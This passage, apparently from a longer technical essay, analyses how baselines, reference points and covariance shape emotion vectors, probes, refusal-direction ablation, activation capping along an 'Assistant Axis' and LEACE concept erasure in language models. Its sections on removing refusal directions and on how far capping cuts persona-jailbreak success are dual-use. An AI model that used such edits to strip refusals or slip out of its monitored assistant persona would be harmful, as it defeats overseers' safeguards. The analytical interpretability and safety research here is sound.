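where c is the common offset and s is the effect of the stories' format. The effect of emotional content has two parts: a is its average over all the emotions in the study, and dₑ is what distinguishes emotion e from that average. The dₑ therefore sum to zero. Each possible baseline removes different terms:

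| Mean subtracted | What the vector for emotion e contains |
|---|---|
| None | c + s + a + dₑ |
| General text, c + g | s − g + a + dₑ |
| Neutral text in the same format, c + s | a + dₑ |
| All the emotions, c + s + a | dₑ |

Anthropic's paper *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean activation across 171 emotions from the mean for each emotion. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories about characters experiencing each emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then averaged over the stories for each emotion. Since every emotion had the same topics, subtracting the mean across emotions largely cancels the effects of topic. They also removed components that vary in neutral text, though they report that their qualitative findings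 hold without this step.

The resulting vectors influenced which of two activities the model chose when asked for its preference. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity, its rating rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the mean of neutral text instead, and describes this as Anthropic's method. The cosine between opposite emotions was positive in every model studied. The lowest value was 0.18, for loving and hostile, and the cosine between happy and sad was 0.32 in SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters). Jeong takes this as a sign that small models organise emotions differently from large ones.

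The baseline could produce the same result. Vectors centered on neutral text all contain a, the part that separates emotional text from neutral text, and this pulls their cosines upwards. Jeong's 20 vectors for SmolLM2 have length one and an average cosine of 0.357, so the squared length of their mean is (1 + 19 × 0.357)/20, or about 0.39. If happy and sad are about as close to that mean as the other emotions are, subtracting it would change their cosine to

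(0.32 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ −0.11

The sign depends on the baseline, then, and a positive cosine doesn't show that a model fails to treat happy and sad as opposites.

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models that Jeong tested, and its results support the same conclusion. Hong built 171 emotion vectors, subtracting the mean over all emotions. For all five pairs of opposites that Hong checked, including happy and sad, the two vectors pushed the model's next-token scores in opposing directions. Comparing these results with Jeong's doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of mean, because Hong also used far more stories, removed neutral-text components and compared token scores instead of the vectors themselves.

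Jeong measured the models' anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for 20 neutral factual sentences, which ranged from 0.686 in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.988 in Gemma-3-1B. The average cosine between emotion vectors in Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.441, and Jeong treats the gap as evidence of genuine emotion structure. But cosines as high as 0.988 almost certainly come from raw activations, whereas the emotion vectors had a mean subtracted, which can lower cosines by itself. Shuffling the emotion labels before averaging would give a fairer baseline. Jeong also tried to correct steering effects for anisotropy by dividing them by one minus the baseline cosine, but this made the results worse for Gemma-3, where the divisor was only 0.012. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), a study of twelve models, recommends using anisotropy as a warning that results may be unreliable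 rather than as a correction factor.

A neutral set can consist of prompts about household objects instead of neutral prose. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) made vectors for hundreds of concepts from prompts of the form "Tell me about London" and subtracted the mean over 152 household objects from each. This cancels the fixed wording, but a vector for London still contains whatever separates cities from household objects, and vectors for very different concepts may share a component that represents not being a household object. They then trained models to report when someone had added such a vector to their activations. The best model noticed 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. The shared component could help a model notice that something had changed, but not name the concept.

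### How the other classes change a vector

With the mean of all classes as the baseline, every class helps to define every vector. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used eight emotions and subtracted from each emotion's mean the average of the other seven means. This amounts to subtracting the mean of all eight. With K classes and an overall mean μ̄,

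μₑ − (sum of the other means)/(K − 1) = [K/(K − 1)] (μₑ − μ̄)

so leaving out the emotion itself makes each vector longer, here by a factor of 8/7, without turning it. The eight vectors sum to zero and therefore span at most seven dimensions. A neutral baseline could add an eighth, running from neutral text to the average emotion. Scores along the eight vectors were enough for a probe to tell positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in one small Qwen model and 91% in another.

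Changing the set of classes does turn the vectors. Suppose four emotions have these means once the common offset is gone, with pleasantness as the first coordinate and arousal as the second:

joy (2, 1), contentment (2, −1), anger (−2, 1), sadness (−2, −1)

The mean of all four is (0, 0), so the joy vector is (2, 1). If the study includes only joy and contentment, the mean is (2, 0) and the joy vector becomes (0, 1), which is pure arousal. If it includes only joy and anger, the mean is (0, 1) and the joy vector becomes (2, 0), which is pure pleasantness. The activations for joy are the same in all three cases.

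Adding one class to K others shifts every existing vector by the same amount:

new vₑ = vₑ − (μ_new − μ̄)/(K + 1)

Adding one emotion to a study of eight moves each existing vector by 1/9 of the new emotion's distance from the old mean. Adding one to a study of 171 moves each vector by 1/172 of that distance. The difference between any two existing vectors, such as joy minus anger, doesn't change.

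Even a long list of emotions can contain more unpleasant ones than pleasant ones. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied Anthropic's procedure to Gemma 2 27B and found that 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side of the main axis. The positive emotions were fewer but lay further out, partly because positions measured from their own mean must sum to zero. The model showed no tendency to place emotions further to the unpleasant side than human ratings of each word's pleasantness predicted, so the imbalance came from the word list. If a monitor used these vectors, a score of zero would represent the average story in a somewhat negative collection rather than the absence of emotion.

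Some effects of the emotion list don't depend on the mean. In Hollowell's study, the second principal component correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.67, but only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. When the analysis was refitted on the 45 emotions that have ratings, that component no longer represented arousal. Dropping the other 126 changed the covariance. A different baseline can't explain the result, because principal component analysis subtracts the mean of whatever vectors it receives.

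The stories matter as well as the list of emotions, because the same stories supply both each emotion's mean and the baseline subtracted from it. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two open models, Gemma and Apertus, using stories written by each. Correlations with arousal reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but stayed below 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model read them.

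### A separate mean for each cluster

One overall mean can't remove a feature that differs from one part of the data to another. This causes trouble for contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model knows without labelled examples. The method turns each question into two prompts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "positive" or "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. A probe assigns each prompt a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises the following loss, summed over all pairs:

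[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every prompt. A probe could make both terms small just by detecting the answer word. To prevent this, the method takes the activations for prompts ending in "positive" and those ending in "negative" separately, subtracts each set's mean, and divides by its standard deviations.

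Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, examined a case, taken from earlier work, in which this isn't enough. They ended half the pairs with one random word, such as "banana", and the other half with another, such as "shed". Both prompts in a pair have the same random word, so one might expect it to cancel in the difference between them. It doesn't if the word also affects how the model represents the answer. In simplified form, the difference between the two activations in pair i is

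Dᵢ = q + yᵢt + zᵢu

Here q is the effect of the answer word, t is the direction the method is meant to find, and u is the random word's influence on the answer word's effect. The signs yᵢ and zᵢ are each +1 or −1, with yᵢ set by which answer is true and zᵢ by the random word. If +1 and −1 are equally common for both, the overall mean is q, and subtracting it leaves yᵢt + zᵢu. The loss favours directions along which the differences vary most, so if u is longer than t, the probe learns to tell "banana" from "shed".

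Within a group of pairs that share a random word, zᵢ is a constant z. The group's mean is q + zu, so subtracting it leaves only yᵢt.

Laurito and colleagues didn't tell the procedure which word each pair contained. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which should cancel any information about the true answer, and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the averages. Then they centered and rescaled each cluster separately. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tested a simpler method that takes the top principal component of the differences. On Mistral-7B, the accuracies were:

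| Test | Method | One mean | Mean per cluster | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word | Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Stated opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Stated opinion | Top component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Factual claims | Contrast-consistent search | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
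| Factual claims | Top component | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In the stated-opinion test, the prompt included a character called Alice giving a randomly chosen verdict on the review. Laurito and colleagues used clustering only in training. For the test data, they went back to subtracting one mean for each answer, so the gains reflect a better direction rather than more favourable centering.

The factual-claims test had no planted distraction, and clustering made no difference. With either kind of centering, accuracy rose to 0.76 for contrast-consistent search and 0.79 for the top component when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. Every prompt in such a run has the same introduction, so there are no groups for clustering to separate. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distracting features but can't distinguish the model's own knowledge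 from that of a character it is simulating.

Subtracting each cluster's mean can also remove too much. If every pair in a cluster has the same true answer, yᵢ is constant there, and the cluster's mean contains t as well. If film reviews clustered by genre and nearly all the horror reviews were negative, subtracting the horror cluster's mean would remove part of the signal.

### Similarity between learned dictionaries

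Centering also affects comparisons between sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that these vectors correspond to concepts, but two training runs on the same data often learn different dictionaries. A variant called the archetypal sparse autoencoder builds its vectors as weighted averages of cluster centres in the data. Its developers reported that dictionaries from different runs agreed much better, as measured by cosine similarity.

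Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute this result. They clustered activations from the sixth layer of a small Pythia model and found that the average cosine similarity between different cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation. In a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Without this subtraction, dictionary vectors that stay near the centres look alike even if they represent different things, which inflates measured agreement between runs.

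These are similarities between cluster centres, not stability scores. Brzozowski and Chung's objection is partly about the offset, but mainly that all the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary. With centered activations and different random starts, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries was still about 0.35 after training on 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

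The figure of 0.002 is less informative than it looks. If K vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. Subtracting a mean close to that of the centres therefore brings the average cosine near zero almost automatically, even if a rogue dimension with high variance still dominates every comparison.

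## The zero point of a removed direction

Removing a difference-in-means direction from an activation depends on where zero lies, although computing the direction does not. Removing a concept requires choosing what an activation looks like without it. Directional ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which treats the zero vector as the point where the concept is absent.

### Why zero may not be neutral

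In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose argue that nothing justifies setting the component along a removed direction to zero. A network's usual level of a behaviour is rarely "none", and its activations often share a large offset from zero. If that offset points partly along the direction, ablation removes that part of it along with the concept. This can move the activation into a region where the model never operates, and the later layers may then produce nonsense.

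Some of these steps are better supported than others. Ablation uses zero as its reference point by definition, and the common offset is well documented. But a large offset matters only if it has a component along the removed direction, and whether it does depends on the model and the concept. Unusual activations also do not always break a model, since some models lose little performance when their massive activations are set to zero. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives some support for the last step. Steering along the curved region that activations normally occupy produced outputs close to the model's natural ones, while steering in a straight line did not.

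Researchers who switch off parts of a network to see what they do face the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component and lists several alternatives, such as the component's mean over a reference set, its value on another input, or the constant that hurts the model's predictions least. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that substituting the mean deletes only the information that varies across the reference set. The choice of reference set therefore affects what is removed. If every reference prompt is in English, for example, the component still carries the information that the text is in English.

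Zero can also be the better choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in small image-recognition networks, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Units in such networks often output exactly zero when their feature is missing from the image, so zero was probably a common value there, whereas the residual stream has no such off state.

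### A scale with a movable zero

Ablation rests on a linear decomposition, which splits an activation into a part at right angles to the direction r and a multiple of r:

h = h⊥ + αr,  α = (r·h)/(r·r)

If α measures how much of the concept is present, setting it to 0 removes the concept. Marshall and colleagues propose an affine decomposition instead, meaning one with a constant term. It requires a reference point h₀, an activation that has some standard amount of the concept:

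h = h₀ + (h − h₀)⊥ + αr,  α = r·(h − h₀)/(r·r)

Now α is 0 at the reference point instead of at the zero vector. Setting it to 0 gives the corrected formula, where u is r scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + (u·h₀)u

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and the last one adds back the reference point h₀'s component along u. Only that component of h₀ affects the result, so two reference sets with very different means give the same result if those means agree along u. Marshall and colleagues set h₀ to μ₋, the mean of examples without the behaviour.

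### The correction in two coordinates

In the two-coordinate example, r is (2, 1) and r·r is 5. The activation (50, 2) is halfway between the two group means. Its dot product with r is 102, so α is 20.4 on the linear scale. Ablation subtracts 20.4 × (2, 1) and leaves (9.2, −18.4). The second coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so the result is about 20 standard deviations below both groups on that coordinate.

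On the linear scale, α averages 19.9 in the group without the concept and 20.9 in the group with it. Ablation subtracts more than twenty units, although the groups differ by only one.

The same activation is (1, 0.5) away from μ₋, which is (49, 1.5). This offset is half of r, so α is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5r gives μ₋, the mean without the concept.

With the pooled mean as the reference point, α would be 0 and (50, 2) would not change, leaving half the concept in it. The amount left depends on the share of examples that have the concept. If 90% of them had it, the pooled mean would be (50.8, 2.4), and every activation would end up with nine tenths of the average difference. Least-squares erasure uses the pooled mean, which suits the goal of making the groups indistinguishable but doesn't make the concept absent.

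Even using μ₋ as the zero point corrects only the average. The activation (59, 2.5) is one standard deviation above that mean in each coordinate, so it is an ordinary example without the concept. Removing the direction relative to μ₋ moves it to (50.6, −1.7), more than three standard deviations below the mean in the second coordinate. The direction points mostly along the first coordinate, where activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the concept, and removal also erases that variation. Avoiding this requires a covariance as well as a mean.

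If every activation is labeled as having the concept or not, a simpler edit is to add μ₋ − μ₊ to each activation that has it. This shifts their mean to that of the other activations and preserves their spread. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that no smaller change, in average squared distance, gives them that mean.

### Tests on refusal

Marshall and colleagues combine the corrected removal with steering. Their method, *affine concept editing*, removes the component measured from μ₋ and then adds a chosen multiple of r:

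h′ = h − (u·h)u + (u·μ₋)u + αr

On average, edited activations match the group without the behaviour along r when α is 0, and the group with it when α is 1. Plain addition has no such fixed points, because the result depends on how much of the behaviour was already present. The example shows the difference for α = 1, starting from each of the two group means:

| Edit | Starting from (49, 1.5) | Starting from (51, 2.5) |
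|---|---|---|
| Add r | (51, 2.5) | (53, 3.5) |
| Ablate from zero, then add r | (11.2, −17.4) | (11.2, −17.4) |
| Ablate from μ₋, then add r | (51, 2.5) | (51, 2.5) |

Marshall and colleagues call a method *standardized* if the same setting produces the same degree of the behaviour whatever the prompt. They tested this with refusal on ten open models, using harmful and harmless requests. Affine editing gave more uniform control than plain addition, though in some models no method controlled refusal fully. Even in a model where affine editing worked well, responses to the two kinds of request were most similar at settings somewhat below 0 and above 1, so the group means weren't quite the right endpoints for the scale. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vectors may be flawed or that ablation may leave some of the information behind. In preliminary trials, least-squares erasure didn't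 help and often made the results worse.

The clearest evidence that the reference point matters comes from a version of RWKV, a recurrent model like Mamba. Ablation from zero made it output strings of unrelated characters, whereas affine editing left its text coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This would follow from the geometry if the offset overlaps more with the direction in RWKV, but the evidence comes from only one model.

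### When zero is close enough

One objection is that setting the removed component to zero works in practice. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 transformers and found little loss of other abilities. That would be surprising if the method regularly pushed activations into ranges the models can't handle.

The formulas show how both findings can be true. For a given direction and layer, the two removals differ by (u·h₀)u, which is the same vector for every activation. After either removal, all activations have the same component along u, so a linear probe trained on that layer would be equally unable to detect the concept. The results are nearly the same when u·h₀ is small compared with the normal spread along u, because h₀ is either close to zero or nearly perpendicular to u. In the example, r has a cosine of 0.91 with μ₋, so the results differ greatly. With the direction (0, 1), the cosine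 would be only 0.03. Ablating (50, 2) from zero would then give (50, 0), and the corrected removal would give (50, 1.5).

The way researchers select directions may also hide the problem. Arditi and colleagues kept a candidate direction only if ablating it changed little besides the targeted behavior. A direction with a large share of the offset would tend to fail this test, so the directions that pass may be those for which zero is a tolerable reference point.

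Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured this overlap as the cosine between the direction and the shared offset in the last layer of eight transformers. Where the cosine was below 0.13, correcting for the offset changed the share of ordinary answers that the edit left unchanged by at most 5 percentage points. Where it was above 0.3, the correction raised that share by 12 to 40 points. However, adding a constant, as affine editing does, was not always enough. In the three models with the most overlap, the share of ordinary answers it altered was 39 to 46 points higher than with a method that kept the offset out of the direction, because activations vary in how far they extend along the offset and a constant can't cancel that variation.

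Neither method did better overall in tests at earlier layers. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) divided each method's effect on the target behaviour by the unintended change in other safety measures. For refusal, affine removal had the better ratio in Llama-3.1-8B (7.9 against 6.7) and Qwen-2.5-7B (9.7 against 4.6). For social bias, ablation from zero had the better ratio in all three models tested (for example, 6.9 against 2.2 in Qwen). But the study applied ablation throughout the model and affine removal at a single layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference point.

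### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

A reference value can also help keep a behaviour stable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift, in which a chat model slips out of its default character as a helpful assistant. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The *Assistant Axis* had each model answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each of 275 roles, giving 1,200 answers per role. The model also answered the same questions as itself, with a neutral prompt or none. Another language model judged which role answers were fully in character, and only those were included in the roles' mean activation, which was subtracted from the default assistant's to get the direction. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering away from it made them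 more likely to adopt other identities.

Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which acts only when the projection onto the axis falls too low. With v the axis scaled to length one and τ the lowest projection allowed,

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v·h is at least τ, the minimum in the formula is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If v·h is lower, the formula raises it to exactly τ. For example, if τ is 10, an activation with a projection of 12 stays the same, while one with a projection of 7 has 3v added to it. When the projection is below τ, capping is therefore the affine removal with τ in place of u·h₀. Despite its name, the cap is a lower bound on the projection, so an activation can still move further towards the assistant end.

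Lu and colleagues chose τ using the 912,000 answers they had already collected to map the models' personas. In these answers, the model spoke as itself, played a role or displayed one of 240 traits, such as calmness or flippancy. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections for τ, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The average default answer also projected to about the 25th percentile.

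If default answers are spread evenly around their mean, a floor at that mean lies above about half of them. Capping would then change many ordinary answers slightly, as well as the few that have drifted a long way. That would make the floor stricter than Anthropic's description suggests, which presents capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range.

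Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama, where they had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona willing to give harmful answers. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. Overall performance didn't fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings slightly improved some scores.

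The reduction is large, but many attacks would still succeed. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, so a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and percentile using these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller, or the side effects worse, on new prompts. They also replayed several conversations in which a simulated user was in distress or becoming delusional. The capped models were more measured and encouraged distressed users to seek support from other people.

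### What other roles or conversations would change

The mean includes 275 characters, so adding one more would hardly move the axis. Using a different kind of character throughout could move it much more. Averaging over many characters keeps what distinguishes them all from the assistant and cancels much of what distinguishes them from one another. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. An axis built only against villains would probably include a component for malice. A floor on that axis might stop more harmful answers while interfering less with harmless role-play, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one.

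The contrast also cancels whatever the assistant shares with every character it plays. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for such shared features in Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders. They compared the default assistant with four role-played personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. Across three layers, 98 of the features they selected were prominent in both the assistant and the role-played personas, but only 12 were prominent in both the assistant and the stories. Subtracting story characters instead of role-played personas would therefore give an axis that keeps more of the features the assistant retains when it plays a role.

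The same set of roles can also yield more than one axis. The first principal component of the role vectors has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of each model. But in both Qwen and Llama, capping along that component was less effective against jailbreaks than capping along the Assistant Axis. In Qwen, a cap at the 1st percentile of that component seemed to work better than one at the 25th.

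The value at the 25th percentile depends on which answers are in the pool. The 275 roles, with 1,200 answers each, account for 330,000 of the 912,000 answers, so most of the rest must come from the trait prompts. If the pool had contained only role-play, its 25th percentile would probably have been much lower, because the default assistant sits near one extreme of the roles, and the cap would then rarely have acted. If the pool had contained only default answers, the 25th percentile would have set a minimum that three quarters of them already exceeded. A developer who used the 25th percentile with a different model and pool could therefore get a very different safeguard.

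The answers in the pool were also replies to single questions, whereas drift develops over a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant range when helping with code, but drifted when users sought emotional support or questioned them about their own nature. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found substantial drift in some of them during long coding sessions in which the model works as an agent. This suggests that a range estimated from short coding chats may not describe longer coding sessions. However, *ContextEcho* scored what the models wrote, not their activations, so it doesn't show where they would fall on the axis.

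Some conversations leave the assistant range because the user wants them to. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved models towards the role-playing end, which would count as drift under a floor set at the average default answer. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, so the measured loss of capability excludes the tasks that capping seems most likely to impair.

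## Whitening: which covariance sets the scale

A mean fixes where a scale starts, but not how large a difference has to be to count as large. In the two-coordinate example, a change of 2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first coordinate and two standard deviations in the second. The covariance matrix Σ holds this information. For reference data with mean m, it is the average of

(h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

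over the activations h. *Whitening* uses it to put every direction on the same scale:

z = W(h − m), with W = Σ^(−1/2)

The whitened data have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. In the example, W divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, so the difference in means changes from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1).

### The Fisher direction

Suppose we want the direction w along which two groups are easiest to tell apart. A natural measure is the gap between the group means along w, divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

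(w·r) / √(wᵀΣw)

After whitening, the standard deviation is the same in every direction, so the best choice is the whitened difference in means, Wr. Using it to score a whitened activation gives

(Wr)·W(h − m) = rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)

In the original coordinates, the best direction is therefore w = Σ⁻¹r, which statisticians call the Fisher direction. In the example it is (2/100, 1/1), or (0.02, 1). The first coordinate has the larger difference in means but receives a fiftieth of the second's weight, because it varies much more for other reasons.

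The group means are 0.25 standard deviations apart along (2, 1) and 1.02 apart along (0.02, 1). If both groups follow normal distributions, the AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.76.

### Reading a concept and writing it

The Fisher direction can have a nonzero weight on a coordinate that the concept doesn't affect. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

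Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish *filters*, the weights that extract a signal, from *patterns*, which show how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The pattern for a single filter w is, up to its length,

a = Σw

which is the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output. For the Fisher direction, Σw is Σ(Σ⁻¹r), or r. The Fisher direction is thus the filter for a concept, and the difference in means is the corresponding pattern.

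This suggests using the filter to read a concept and the pattern to write it. Suppose we start at the mean without the concept, (49, 1.5). Adding r takes us to the mean with the concept, (51, 2.5). Adding 1.04 times the Fisher direction takes us to (49.02, 2.54), which gets the same score from the Fisher probe. But if later layers read the concept from the first coordinate, only the first edit will have much effect on them. This fits Im and Li's finding that difference-in-means vectors steered better than classifier weights.

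A pattern describes how a concept appears in the data, though, not how the model uses it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found difference-in-means vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They studied five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking, using the outputs of individual attention heads in three open models. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour such answers less.

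These vectors were already patterns, so confusing filters with patterns can't explain this result. Torop and colleagues found that adding an ordinary vector shifted later heads towards their own "concept present" side, while adding an inverted one shifted them the other way. The average shift, which can be measured without generating any text, distinguished 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91. They then applied this test to an established method that steers the most discriminative heads together, and reversed the sign of any vector that failed. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

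Torop and colleagues selected the most extreme cases, so their study doesn't show how common inversion is. They also steered heads rather than the residual stream, but a similar reversal appeared in the residual stream when Hong reproduced Anthropic's emotion study in Llama 3.1 8B. In Claude, emotion vectors that were more active on preferred activities also raised the model's preference when added, with a correlation of 0.85 across emotions. In Llama the correlation was −0.96, although the shifts were at most about 5 Elo points, compared with hundreds in Claude. Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulled the average down. So even with a good detection score and the right kind of vector, the direction of steering's effect has to be tested by intervening.

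### LEACE for a yes-or-no concept

Removing a concept involves both kinds of direction. LEACE looks complicated in its general form, but for a yes-or-no concept it reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·r)] r, with w = Σ⁻¹r

This follows because the covariance between the activation and the label is a multiple of r, the difference in means, so the matrix P in the general formula projects onto a single line. Every activation therefore moves along r. The fraction in brackets sets how far, and it depends on the Fisher direction w and hence on the covariance. LEACE uses the covariance of all the data instead of the scatter within groups, but this shortens w without changing its direction, so the fraction stays the same.

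The activation (60, 2) is one standard deviation from the pooled mean in the first coordinate and equal to the mean in the second. For this activation, the table compares LEACE with orthogonal removal, which uses the same mean but has r in place of w.

| Removal | Subtracted from (60, 2) | Result | Average squared change over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (8, 4) | (52, −2) | 81 |
| LEACE | (0.38, 0.19) | (59.62, 1.81) | 6 |

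Orthogonal removal counts the deviation of 10 in the first coordinate as four units of the concept, so it pushes the second coordinate four standard deviations below average. LEACE counts the same deviation as 0.19 units, because the first coordinate often varies that much within either group.

*LEACE* shows that an affine edit erases the concept if and only if it maps the difference in means to zero. This leaves us free to choose the plane onto which the edit moves the points. The plane at right angles to w gives the smallest average change under every measure of length that comes from an inner product, so we don't need to decide first which coordinates matter more. Orthogonal projection isn't the smallest edit because it moves each point to the nearest point on the plane at right angles to r, and erasure doesn't require that plane.

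### What the guarantee covers

After the edit, both groups have the same mean. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean, so it gives both groups the same average score. The paper proves that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation, for any convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimises.

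The guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. Suppose half of one group lies at −1 and half at 1, while two thirds of the other lies at 1 and one third at −2. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 58% of cases correctly if the groups are the same size. Nonlinear classifiers can exploit differences in spread or shape even more, and a language model's later layers are nonlinear. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

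The equality of means also applies only to the data set as a whole. In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from BERT's activations, and accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem because women and men can have the same mean overall but different means among nurses or surgeons.

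### A wrong covariance and a changed difference in means

The biographies illustrate a more general problem. Suppose we fit LEACE on one data set and use it on another, where the difference in means is r̃ instead of r. After the edit, the groups still differ by

r̃ − [(w·r̃) / (w·r)] r

If r̃ equals r, this is zero for any w that isn't orthogonal to r, so a badly estimated covariance doesn't affect the erasure. It does damage everything else, because it changes how far each activation moves. If we mixed up the two variances in the example, LEACE would subtract about (10, 5) from (60, 2), which is worse than orthogonal removal. A wrong mean m doesn't affect the erasure either, since it shifts every activation by the same amount.

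A changed difference in means does break the erasure, unless the new difference lies along the same line. Suppose the groups in the new data differ by (12, 1) instead of (2, 1), perhaps because the positive examples also have a different topic. With the same covariance, the edit leaves a difference of (9.6, −0.2). A newly trained linear classifier could separate the edited groups with an AUROC of 0.76, the same as the Fisher direction achieved on the original groups before the edit. More data from the original source would improve the estimate of r for that source, but wouldn't help with the new topic.

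Editing one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so the data for fitting later edits changes too. *LEACE* handles this with *concept scrubbing*, which fits and applies an edit at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and repeats the process there. The researchers used this to erase part of speech at every layer, with about 4 million tokens resembling each model's training text as reference data. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also equalises the group means but ignores correlations between coordinates. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

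| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Based on SAL alone, LLaMA-7B would appear to depend far more on part of speech than the LEACE result suggests. SAL left the LLaMA models with a higher loss than the 2.90 they would get by ignoring context and predicting tokens from their frequency alone. The covariance may not explain the whole gap between SAL and LEACE, because SAL also lacks the constant term that keeps the mean in place.

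### When ordinary steering is already optimal

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that directional ablation and LEACE are the same operation if the activations have zero mean, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. The simplified formula shows that a weaker condition is enough: the mean has no component along r, and Σ does not change the direction of r, so w and r point the same way. Raw activations with a large offset and a few dominant directions will usually fail both parts of this condition, though a particular direction may come close to meeting them.

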